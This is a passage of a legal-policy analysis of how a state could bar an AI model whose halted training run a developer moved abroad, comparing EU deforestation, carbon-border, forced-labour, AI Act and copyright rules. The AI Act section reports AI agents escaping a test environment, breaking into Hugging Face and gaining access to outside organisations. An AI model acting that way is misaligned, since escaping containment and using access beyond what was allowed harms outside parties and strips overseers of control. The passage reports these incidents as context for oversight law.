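3. At €75.36 a certificate, the charge is about €56.

If the producer paid a carbon price at home, the importer can also deduct that, unless a rebate cancelled it out. With a Chinese carbon price of €10 a tonne, the producer would have paid €20 on the 2 tonnes, and if all of it is deductible, the charge falls to about €36. The importer gets no deduction for other climate rules, such as a requirement that steel mills install cleaner furnaces, although the mills' measured emissions will be lower.

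If the producer refuses to let a verifier in and the default value is 3 tonnes, the mark-up raises it to 3.3. The importer then owes certificates for 2.044 tonnes, a charge of about €154. By 2034, with the same certificate price and no deduction for free allowances, the charge would be about €151 even for the verified tonne.

Real differences can be larger. In *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, Smith gives a charge of €254.13 a tonne for one type of Indian hot-rolled coil when default emissions values are used, and cites an estimate that using actual data could cut the charge to about a fifth of that. EUROMETAL warns in *EU Commission publishes first CBAM certificate price* that small and medium-sized importers who can't verify their suppliers' emissions face costs that could put them out of business.

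Importers have not yet had to pay. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and according to Mondaq, importers must declare their 2026 imports and surrender the certificates for them by 30 September 2027. From 2027, importers must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the emissions in their imports so far that year, after the adjustment for free allowances. An importer that surrenders too few pays a penalty of at least €100 for each missing certificate and must still surrender the missing certificates.

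### The American presumption of forced labour

American law has prohibited imports made with forced labour since the Tariff Act of 1930. But customs officials needed some evidence about the particular goods or producer before they could stop a shipment. Such evidence is very hard to get in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and placed others in compulsory work programmes. Congress responded in December 2021 with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, whose main provision took effect in June 2022.

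Under the Act, officials presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a published list. The rule applies to any quantity, so a shirt sewn in Vietnam is barred if some of its cotton grew in Xinjiang. A group of government agencies keeps the list, which had 144 entries by January 2025. A company can be listed for taking workers from the Xinjiang government's labour programmes or for buying materials from the region for certain purposes, even if its factory is elsewhere in China.

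When customs officers detain a shipment, the importer has two ways to get it released. One is to show that the presumption doesn't apply because nothing in the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company. This means tracing the materials back through every supplier, with purchase orders, production records and shipping documents for each stage. For cotton, laboratories can help by measuring chemical traces of the soil and water where the plant grew.

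Alternatively, the importer can admit the connection and try to prove that no forced labor was used. The Act requires "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard in American law. The importer must also have followed the official guidance and answered every question from customs, and customs must report any exception it grants to Congress. Several international auditing firms stopped inspecting factories in Xinjiang in 2020 because workers there could not speak freely. An importer can hardly meet the standard without credible audits, so nearly everyone who wins release proves that the goods came from elsewhere.

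If the importer fails, customs refuses entry. The importer can usually ship the goods to another country, or it can challenge the decision and eventually take the matter to the Court of International Trade.

### What B could borrow

| | Deforestation Regulation | CBAM | Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact abroad | Forest clearance since 2020, and compliance with local law | Greenhouse gases released in production | Forced labour |
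| Who must prove it | First seller in the EU | Authorised importer | Importer of goods linked to Xinjiang or a listed company |
| Standard of proof | No more than negligible risk | Verified emissions | Clear and convincing evidence, or proof that no such link exists |
| If evidence is missing | No sale | Default value with a mark-up | No entry |
| If the fact is bad | No sale | A higher charge | No entry |

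A charge would suit B least. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever mill emits it, so a price per tonne can represent the harm, but a model's danger has no comparable unit. If A halted the run because the model could help someone attack a power grid, the model would be just as dangerous after the developer paid. B might still use a charge to remove the profit from moving, as the EU does with steel. That could work if A had only demanded expensive safety tests, because the developer would save a definite sum by leaving. But a permanent halt would cost the developer everything it expected to earn from the model, and a charge that large would amount to a ban.

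Default values are more useful. B could assume the worst about any suspect model whose developer withholds its training records, which would give developers with clean records a reason to disclose them. B could also accept the findings of an accredited private verifier whom the developer lets into its data centre. The verifier would not need B's authority to enter, although C could forbid the visit.

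A presumption works best against a narrow group. If B presumed that every model in the world came from a halted run, thousands of harmless small firms would have to prove otherwise. The American law limits this burden by naming a region and a list of companies. B could list the developer that A ordered to stop and any firm known to have received the checkpoint, and presume that every large model they release afterwards comes from the halted run. A listed developer could respond with dated logs and checkpoints showing that it trained the model from scratch. Unlisted developers could sell as before, but so could a firm that had secretly bought the checkpoint. B would also need a fair way for companies to contest a listing. B could instead apply the presumption to every model trained in C, as the American law does to goods from Xinjiang, but this would burden developers who had nothing to do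 with the halted run.

B could copy the early cut-off date in the Deforestation Regulation. Passing a statute may well take longer than the developer needs to finish the run, but B's government could announce at once that the future statute will cover every run halted after the announcement. B could also copy the rule that makes a local business answerable for a foreign supplier, but models delivered online do not pass through customs, so B would have to find other places to stop them.

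C can obstruct any of these designs by making it a crime to hand over training records, much as the Indonesian vice-minister's reading of the law would keep plantation data from the EU. Since the seller has to supply the proof, such a law would hurt C's own developers more than B. They would pay the default rate under a charge and lose access to B's market under a ban or a presumption. This would include developers of unrelated models who had done nothing wrong but couldn't prove it.

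### Legal where it was made

The Deforestation Regulation's second requirement, that goods be legal in the country of production, looks like the obvious precedent for B, which is also meant to give effect to another state's decision. The relevant laws are those that affect the legal status of the land, including rules on land use, the environment, labour, human rights, the consent of indigenous peoples, tax, corruption and trade. The operator needs "adequately conclusive and verifiable information" that the producer complied with them. European officials may therefore have to interpret Brazilian land law, for example. For timber from a country with an approved licensing scheme, however, they accept that country's export licence as proof of legality.

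If B adopted the same test, it would bar any model whose training broke the law of the place where it happened. The relocated model would pass, because the developer trained it lawfully in A until the order and in C after that.

The developer may still have broken A's law between the two stages, when it copied the checkpoint to C. The copying was illegal if A's order also forbade any transfer of the weights, or if an existing export control covered them. An order to stop training would not alone make it illegal. B could then refuse any model built from a checkpoint that left another country unlawfully. This would be fairly easy to defend, because B would be respecting A's law about an act that began on A's territory, and C's permission to train doesn't determine what may leave A. B could even accept a certificate from A as proof that an export was lawful, as the EU accepts timber licences.

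A careful developer could get round this rule. It might keep routine backups in C, so that the checkpoint would already be there when the order came and nothing would have to cross a border afterwards. Or it might delete the checkpoint and repeat the whole run in C. With 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, that would take about 116 days instead of 46, a significant delay but perhaps not a prohibitive one.

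EU law had a similar gap. The Timber Regulation, which the Deforestation Regulation repeals from 30 December 2026, relies on local law alone, so it lets in wood from a forest that the local government allowed a company to clear. The EU closed the gap by adding its own requirement that goods be deforestation-free, whatever the local government permits. B could likewise bar any model whose training someone continued or repeated after a recognised authority ordered it to stop, even if the host state allowed this.

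That would cover the backup and the repeated run, but B's rule would depend on A's opinion of a single training run. The EU, by contrast, defines a forest by measurements that anyone can apply to a satellite image, and it applies the same definition to its own farmers. If A halted the run for a poor reason, such as protecting a rival company, B would be helping it do so. B's regulator should therefore examine A's reasons before recognising the order, using published criteria that would also justify stopping a run in B. C would have more reason to object to such a standard than to a test of legality, because C's permission would no longer count.

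B could apply both tests, as the EU does. The export test would cover a developer that copied the checkpoint in defiance of A, and it would conflict least with C. B would need its own standard for a developer that already had a backup in C or started over.

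## What the EU AI Act requires of models trained abroad

The European Union already sets conditions on AI models wherever developers train them. Most of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concerns AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications. One chapter concerns general-purpose models, the large models on which many of these products run. No rule in that chapter bars a model because a foreign authority ordered its training to stop, so if B were the EU, it would need another ground for excluding the relocated model.

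### Supply in the Union as the trigger

Article 2 of the Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means first making it available there, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Act therefore covers an American company that offers a model to French customers through an online interface, even if it trained the model in Texas and the weights never leave Texas. It would not cover the company if it sold the same model only in Brazil. Scott calls this kind of reach territorial extension.

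European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training the relocated model took 10^27 operations, ten thousand times that threshold.

Under the Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the documentation and deals with the Commission, but the developer still has to make the model safe. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act's duties for importers and distributors apply only to AI systems. The Act therefore does not make a local business answerable for a foreign supplier's general-purpose model, whereas the Deforestation Regulation does make local businesses answerable for foreign suppliers' goods.

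Two exclusions limit what the Act covers before a model goes on the market. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, which might include a university's experimental model but not one that a company hopes to sell. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market. Read literally, this exempts the entire training run abroad up to the day of release. But it gives a developer that plans to sell in the EU less freedom than it seems to, because several duties that apply on release concern what the developer should have done during training.

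### Duties that go back to the training run

Every provider must document how it trained its model. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a form for this in the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. The form covers the training process, the computing resources and the energy used. Signatories keep each version for ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. An accurate record of the relocated model would probably show that the training run stopped in A and resumed in C. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, which under recital 106 should apply wherever the training takes place.

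Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. This is roughly a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. The Act presumes this risk once a model meets the 10^25 threshold, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add other models to the category, using criteria such as the size of the data set, test results and reach in the EU market.

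The run in the example would pass 10^25 operations when it was 1 per cent complete, after about 28 hours on 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier for C. The two-week period for notifying the Commission starts when the developer meets the threshold or learns that it will, and a developer that has budgeted 10^27 operations knows before training begins that it will.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware behind it from attack. The Code of Practice makes these duties more specific. A signatory writes a framework that defines tiers of risk and states which of them it will accept. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and show it to the AI Office within five business days. It must also give independent evaluators access to the model. The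 commitment that bears most directly on a training run, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), is that signatories assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and go ahead with development, sale and use only if they find the risks acceptable.

Suppose the developer has signed the Code and A halted the run because the model was becoming dangerous. The developer must decide that the risks are acceptable before it continues in C. But it makes that decision itself, using criteria it wrote, so it can disagree with A and continue. It would later have to defend its assessment to the AI Office, which could compare it with A's assessment.

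European officials cannot enforce any of this in C while the run is under way. If the developer skips every assessment, finishes training and then offers the model in Germany, the Commission can ask for the assessments that were due months earlier and fine the developer if they don't exist. A developer therefore has a reason to comply from the first day of training only if it expects to sell in the EU. The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

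### The Commission's powers and their use so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Only the Commission enforces these duties, while national authorities handle most of the rest of the Act, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model, which can include its source code.

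Under Article 93, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with the duties on documentation and representation, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively binding, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the power to fine also took effect on 2 August. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, even if it earned only a small part of its income in the EU.

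The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, changed little of this. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission's online text, which marks every passage the Omnibus amended, shows no changes to Articles 92 and 93. The amended Article 2 still covers foreign providers of general-purpose models in the same words.

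So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to an Agence Europe report that Soares cites. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

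That question followed two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already mentioned withdrawing or recalling models "in extreme cases". The Commission had announced no such step by early December.

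In mid-October, more than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Commission was still gathering information. This pace would be a problem in the example, where a developer with 100,000 chips in C could finish the run in 46 days. The unit that evaluates models is also small, with 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

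### Excluding the relocated model as a systemic risk

If the developer finishes the run and offers the model in the EU, the Commission could easily classify it as a model with systemic risk, because its training far exceeded the threshold. But the classification would only subject the developer to the stricter duties. Companies may lawfully sell such models, as the leading developers do.

To demand safety measures, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Article 92 allows an evaluation after an alert from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, and the panel could base its alert on the findings behind A's order. The evaluators would then have to test the finished model. If A had ordered the run stopped because the model was learning to design pathogens, they would check whether the version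 on sale helps people to do that. If it does, the Commission has a case, but it would have the same case against a model whose training nobody had ordered stopped. If the developer has taught the model to refuse and the refusals withstand attempts to bypass them, the developer's defiance of A would hardly substantiate the Commission's concern.

The Commission would have more trouble if A had stopped the run as a precaution, for example because nobody could predict what the model would be able to do at full size, or because the tests were no longer reliable. Those are good reasons to halt a run, but the Commission would need firmer evidence to take a product off the market.

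Article 93 leaves some room for a bolder approach. The only condition it sets for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission might argue that withdrawal is appropriate whenever a developer has moved a run abroad to escape a safety order. Without other evidence, this argument would probably fail in court, because EU measures must be proportionate and the Act is meant to control the risks of models on the EU market, not to enforce foreign regulators' orders. The developer could also offer to reduce the risk by other means, and the Commission can make such an offer binding and close the case.

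The Commission would have a better argument if the developer had neglected its own duties, for example by rushing the training run in C without assessing the risks. It could then fine the developer and try to keep the model off the market until the developer had assessed them. But the power to order compliance in Article 93 covers Article 53, on documentation, and Article 54, on representatives, but not Article 55, on systemic risk. The Commission would have to rely on its general power to restrict a model, and it would no longer have a reason to do so once the developer had produced a satisfactory assessment.

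A withdrawal would also apply only to one model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can respond that they have shut down that model and are using another. Whether a modified version still counts as the same model depends partly on the Commission's guidelines. If the EU wants to exclude a model simply because it came from a halted run, it will have to amend the Act or pass a new law.

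### Models still in testing

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies before a release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both statements.

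Scannell's reading fits the text better. Under Article 2, supplying a model triggers the Act, whereas the official's argument would make harm to the market the trigger, which is closer to the effects doctrine. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an escape is hardly a planned test. The Commission has a stronger case when the developer later sells the model, because it can then enforce duties that extend back to the training. Soares quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who sees no clear consensus on unreleased models.

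The Commission has an interest in the wider reading, because otherwise it would learn of such incidents only when companies chose to report them. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in May. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was also reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

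### Models kept for internal use

A developer may keep the relocated model inside the company and never release it. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports arguments both for and against the Act covering such a model.

The case against coverage begins with a difference in the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to AI systems when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product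 or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

Under the same recital, a model also counts as placed on the market once the provider has built it into its own AI system and put that system into service. Pistillo considers this the most persuasive argument for coverage. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs software that lets it do things like read files and run code, and the model and software together are an AI system. If the company's engineers in the EU use that system, the provider has put it into service for its own use there, so the model counts as placed on the market. The recital's exception for purely internal processes fits this reading, since it would be unnecessary if internal use never counted. The exception also implies that the duties apply when the internal work is essential to a product the company sells.

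Pistillo also considers, but doubts, a broader argument that a company places a model on the market whenever it uses the model in its own business. The Deforestation Regulation defines commercial activity in a similar way, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But this reading would make "placing on the market" almost indistinguishable from "putting into service".

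A developer that uses its model for AI research might invoke Article 2(6)'s exclusion for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exclusion narrowly, because it requires that science be the model's sole purpose, and recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific work under controlled conditions from product development. Under that test, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that helps to build the company's next commercial release.

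The Act's text remains a problem for the wider reading, because the argument from AI systems depends on a recital at its most important step, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. But the narrow reading would oddly apply the Act to a modest AI system used inside a company while exempting the company's most powerful model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt, and points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face.

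Even the wider reading would probably not cover the developer in C, because that reading still requires use in the Union. If all the engineers who work with the relocated model are in C, nobody has put it into service in the EU. The Act also applies to AI systems abroad if their output is used in the Union, so the developer might come under it by sending the model's research results to an office in Dublin. It can avoid that by keeping the results in C. If the developer uses the model to build a successor and sells the successor in the EU, the Commission could argue that the internal work was essential to a product, but it would still need to link that work to the Union. Examining the successor itself would be much easier.

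## Copyright claims against models trained abroad

The fullest legal argument about excluding AI models because of how they were trained abroad concerns copyright. Developers train large models on copies of web pages, books and pictures, many of which are copyrighted. Countries differ on whether this requires permission, so a developer can train a model in a country with lenient law and sell it in one with strict law. Authors and publishers in the strict country are then in much the same position as B, because they object to training that happened elsewhere and their own courts can reach only the finished model.

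### The European opt-out

Anyone who copies a protected work normally needs the owner's permission. A 2019 EU directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find things like patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine, for scientific research, whatever they can lawfully access. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers, but lets owners opt out, after which a commercial developer needs a licence. On the open web, owners must opt out in a form that machines can read, such as robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs should not access.

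Scholars disagree about whether training a generative model counts as mining. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, addressed the question in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), on a claim by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that, in Szpunar's view, the exception usually covers training, provided the developer had lawful access to the works and did not take them from pirate sites. But Szpunar also advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on this publisher's articles. He had asked Google at the hearing where it did its training and which law applied, according to Guadamuz's *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026). If the Court takes his advice, its judgment will not settle whether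 the exception covers training or which law applies.

The AI Act builds on the opt-out by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model, under Article 53(1)(c), to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Recital 106 extends this duty to providers that did their copying outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU market "by applying lower copyright standards".

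### Whether a recital can reach training in Japan

João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, doubts that the extension works. He objected in a Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, and developed the argument in a policy brief of the same title for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that had support from Meta and Google for the project. In the brief, Quintais (2025) borrows an example from another scholar, Alexander Peukert. A company does all its copying and training in Japan, where the law on mining differs from the EU's, and then offers the model in Europe. A European copyright owner who had opted out then sues the company.

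A copyright owner would probably lose a claim under EU law against a company that copied the works only in Japan and then sold the trained model in Europe. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law covers copying within that country, and EU choice-of-law rules follow the same principle. Japanese law therefore decides whether the copying was infringement. Selling the model in Europe does not infringe the EU rules on text and data mining, because the mining is over by then. Recital 106 of the AI Act does not change this result, because a recital cannot create duties by itself. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but the copying in Japan did not break that law because the law did not apply to it.

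Other scholars have tried to connect the copying in Japan with the sale in Europe. Eleonora Rosati argues that the copying is functionally essential to the model, so both belong to a single process with a link to the EU. Peukert suggests a compromise in which the duty would apply if the developer had copied websites from servers in the EU. Quintais replies to Rosati that EU law treats copying a work and supplying a trained model as separate acts. He also finds Peukert's compromise impractical, because large websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world and it can be hard to tell which one the developer used.

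Giuseppe Abbamonte defends the duty more simply, as a "market entry requirement" that follows from the Act's general rule on supply in the EU. A company that wants to sell in Europe must respect European opt-outs, just as a toymaker must meet European safety standards. This argument again relies on the EU's control over entry to its market, and it does not require the company to have infringed anyone's copyright.

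Quintais has the stronger argument about infringement. Rosati's single-process argument resembles the reasoning in the aviation case, where the Court of Justice allowed the EU to count emissions over the Atlantic, but the directive in that case expressly covered the whole flight. Quintais is less persuasive against Abbamonte's defence. He accepts that a provider might breach the AI Act without infringing copyright, and would then face administrative penalties rather than a lawsuit from the copyright owner. He thinks it unreasonable to penalise a company that complied with the law that applied to it, but process conditions often have that effect. For example, the Deforestation Regulation bars beef from newly cleared land even if the farmer had a permit.

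His remaining objection, about drafting, is a serious one. The EU mentioned foreign training in a recital, but tied the article itself to copyright law that doesn't apply outside the EU. The Commission can still point to the second half of Article 53(1)(c), on identifying and respecting opt-outs, since a crawler in Japan can read a robots.txt file as easily as one in France. An article requiring providers to respect opt-outs wherever they trained would have left much less to argue about. B could make the same mistake if it barred models whose developers had disobeyed A's order, because a developer could reply that the order had no force in C. B should instead list the facts that lead to exclusion in the operative part of its statute.

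The level-playing-field argument is a reason for a legislature to want such a rule, but it does not prove that the EU enacted one. If the place of copying decides which copyright law applies, a strict law encourages European developers to do their copying in Japan too. Copyright owners gain little from that, and the EU loses the training work. A state that halts dangerous training runs without controlling imports of models gives its developers a similar reason to leave.

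Even a well-drafted article would miss some of the copying. Organisations such as Common Crawl and LAION gather web pages or prepare datasets that developers then use for training. They do not supply general-purpose models, so Article 53 does not bind them. An early draft of the voluntary Code of Practice would have had developers check whether their data suppliers had respected opt-outs. In the 2024 post, Quintais preferred this kind of voluntary extension to a compulsory one. However, developers can decline to sign the code. Its third draft also no longer referred to recital 106, and it was unclear whether the commitments still covered copying abroad.

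### The European Parliament's proposed bar

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to ask for a much stronger rule. Paragraph 16 of its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), would apply EU copyright law to any generative model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. A model whose developer had not complied would be "barred from being placed or made available on the EU market". The resolution is not binding, since the power to propose EU legislation belongs to the Commission.

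The proposal differs from the AI Act in who could enforce it and in the usual penalty. At present, a copyright owner who suspects that a developer in Japan ignored an opt-out can only complain to the AI Office, because the Act gives private parties no right to sue. If EU copyright law itself covered the training, the owner could sue the developer. The Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model whose provider breaches Article 53, but it can also impose only a fine. Under paragraph 16, exclusion from the EU market would be automatic.

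Members of the Parliament seem to have been unsure whether covering foreign training required new law. Paragraph 16 calls for the territoriality principle to be "construed" to cover such training, which suggests judges could extend the principle by interpretation. A recital in the same resolution says the principle must be "adapted", and only as far as EU and international law permit. If Quintais is right, judges could not extend it by interpretation.

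Paragraph 16 also sets no minimum level of infringement. If a developer copied a billion web pages and overlooked the opt-outs on a thousand of them, the bar would apply on a literal reading. The developer may then have to retrain the model to get the bar lifted, since it cannot simply remove those pages from the finished weights. The Deforestation Regulation is just as strict about a single cleared plot, but a trader can leave that plot's soya out of the shipment. This would be less of a problem for B's bar, which depends on one large event, the continuation of a halted run, rather than on a billion small acts of copying.

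Another difficulty is that owners seldom know which works a developer used. In paragraph 24 the Parliament asked for a rebuttable presumption. If the provider of a generative model had not fully met its transparency duties, a court would presume that it had used the protected works unless the provider proved otherwise. Unlike the American presumption about forced labour, this one would cover products from anywhere, but only if the provider had withheld information.

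How fair the presumption is depends on how much information a provider must disclose. The Parliament wanted an itemised list of every protected work in the training data. Almost no developer could supply one for web-scale data, so the presumption would apply to nearly all of them. B could ask for much less, such as dated logs of the few large runs that led to the model, which honest developers should have.

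The European Commission's written reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, goes through the resolution by paragraph number but does not mention paragraph 16. It explains Article 53(1)(c) without discussing training outside the EU. In answer to paragraph 24, it describes the existing template for summaries of training data, in which a large provider lists the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it copied from. The Commission promises to review the 2019 directive and to "explore the need" for other ways of helping copyright owners get information, but it does not offer a bar or a presumption.

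### Getty Images v Stability AI

British law already has a rule about goods made abroad in a way that would have been unlawful at home. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, tried to apply it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI. Getty also claimed at first that Stability had infringed copyright by training the model in the United Kingdom. Stability said all the training took place elsewhere, according to DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025). Getty withdrew the training claim during the trial for lack of evidence. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that, as a result, nobody yet knows whether training on protected works without a licence infringes British copyright.

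Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. Section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits importing an infringing copy into the United Kingdom, except for private and domestic use. Section 23 prohibits, among other things, selling such a copy or possessing it in the course of a business. Both sections apply only if the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy.

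Section 27(3) defines an infringing copy to include an imported article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. For example, a novel may be out of copyright in one country but still protected in the UK. If a printer in the first country lawfully produces copies and a dealer ships them to London, they are infringing copies because printing them in the UK would have infringed copyright. The dealer is liable if he had reason to know the facts.

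Getty applied the same reasoning to Stable Diffusion. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty argued the imported model was an infringing copy because producing its weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed Getty's copyright. Getty did not claim that the model contained its photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. Briffa's *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she accepted that an "article" need not be a physical object, so the weights could count as one even though users downloaded them. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* reports her reasoning that using infringing copies to make something does not make the result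 an infringing copy.

Both readings have merit. The definition depends on how the article was made and does not mention its contents, which favours Getty. But a historian might photocopy a rival's book without permission while writing her own. Making her book would then involve an infringement, yet few people would call it an infringing copy if it reproduced nothing from the rival's. The judge's reading avoids that result because it depends on the contents. Getty's would need a way to distinguish the historian's book from Stability's model, perhaps by how much each depends on the copying.

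In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She said the appeal had "a real prospect of success" on a point about which reasonable lawyers might differ, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear it in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). The court had published no judgment by early December 2026.

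The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy". Popple and Acton (2026) note that the court will not reconsider whether Stable Diffusion stores the works. In *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*, Slaughter and May expects that if Getty wins on the meaning, the judges will then decide whether making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. That would require them to address the question about domestic training that the trial left open.

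If the High Court's reading stands, a developer can avoid British copyright law by training a model elsewhere and importing weights that contain no copies. Ives, Houston and Barker write in *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* that the ruling may encourage developers to do this, and the music industry has given a similar warning about offshore training.

### The same test for a halted run

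The two readings correspond to two kinds of rule that B might adopt. The High Court looked at what the model contains. A rule based on contents suits a state that worries about dangerous abilities, because its officials can test the finished model. But it cannot exclude a model merely because someone finished a training run that had been ordered to stop, since a stop order leaves no trace in the weights, as a stored photograph would.

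Getty's reading asks what would have happened if the developer had made the model at home. This test of hypothetical domestic making does capture the process. Adapted to training runs, it would exclude a model if all of these conditions held:

1. Someone offers the model in B or proposes to do so.
2. A training run outside B produced the model's weights, or produced a checkpoint from which someone trained them.
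3. If that run had taken place in B, B's law would have required the developer to stop it before the point it actually reached.

The second condition addresses the problem of the historian's photocopies by specifying which earlier steps count as part of making the model. The third condition makes C's permission irrelevant, just as the foreign printer's freedom to print is irrelevant in London. It also covers a developer that repeats the whole training run in C, whereas a rule about unlawfully exported checkpoints would not.

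B would first need a law on stopping training runs that applies to its own developers. Without one, its courts would face the same problem as the British judges, who must decide whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright before they can say whether making Stable Diffusion there would have infringed. B would struggle to copy such a law from elsewhere, since Perez found no binding duty to stop a training run.

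The law would also have to specify when a developer must stop. If it only let an official order a halt whenever that seemed wise, nobody could be confident what the official would have done about a training run in another country. Copyright law works for this purpose because a court can apply a settled rule to hypothetical facts. B might, for example, require a developer to stop once a checkpoint gives substantial help in designing a pathogen, and not to resume until the developer has shown that it can prevent such help.

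Suppose A halted the run at 6 × 10^26 operations because its tests had found this ability. B's regulator could examine A's results, conclude that a developer in B would have had to stop too, and exclude the finished model. If A had halted the run only because the run had reached a ceiling on operations, and B had no ceiling, the model could enter B's market. B would therefore be applying its own law, using A's findings as evidence, and could not support an order from A that went further than B's law.

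If the test does not require an order to stop training, it also covers runs that nobody halted. A developer that trained in C from the start, with C's approval and no objection from anyone else, would lose access to B's market if B's law would have stopped the training. That treats foreign and domestic developers alike, but B's regulator would have to reconstruct the training history of every large model on its market. B could reduce the work by examining only runs that some public authority had ordered to stop, and then deciding each case under its own law. However, it would then miss equally dangerous runs in countries that never issue such orders.

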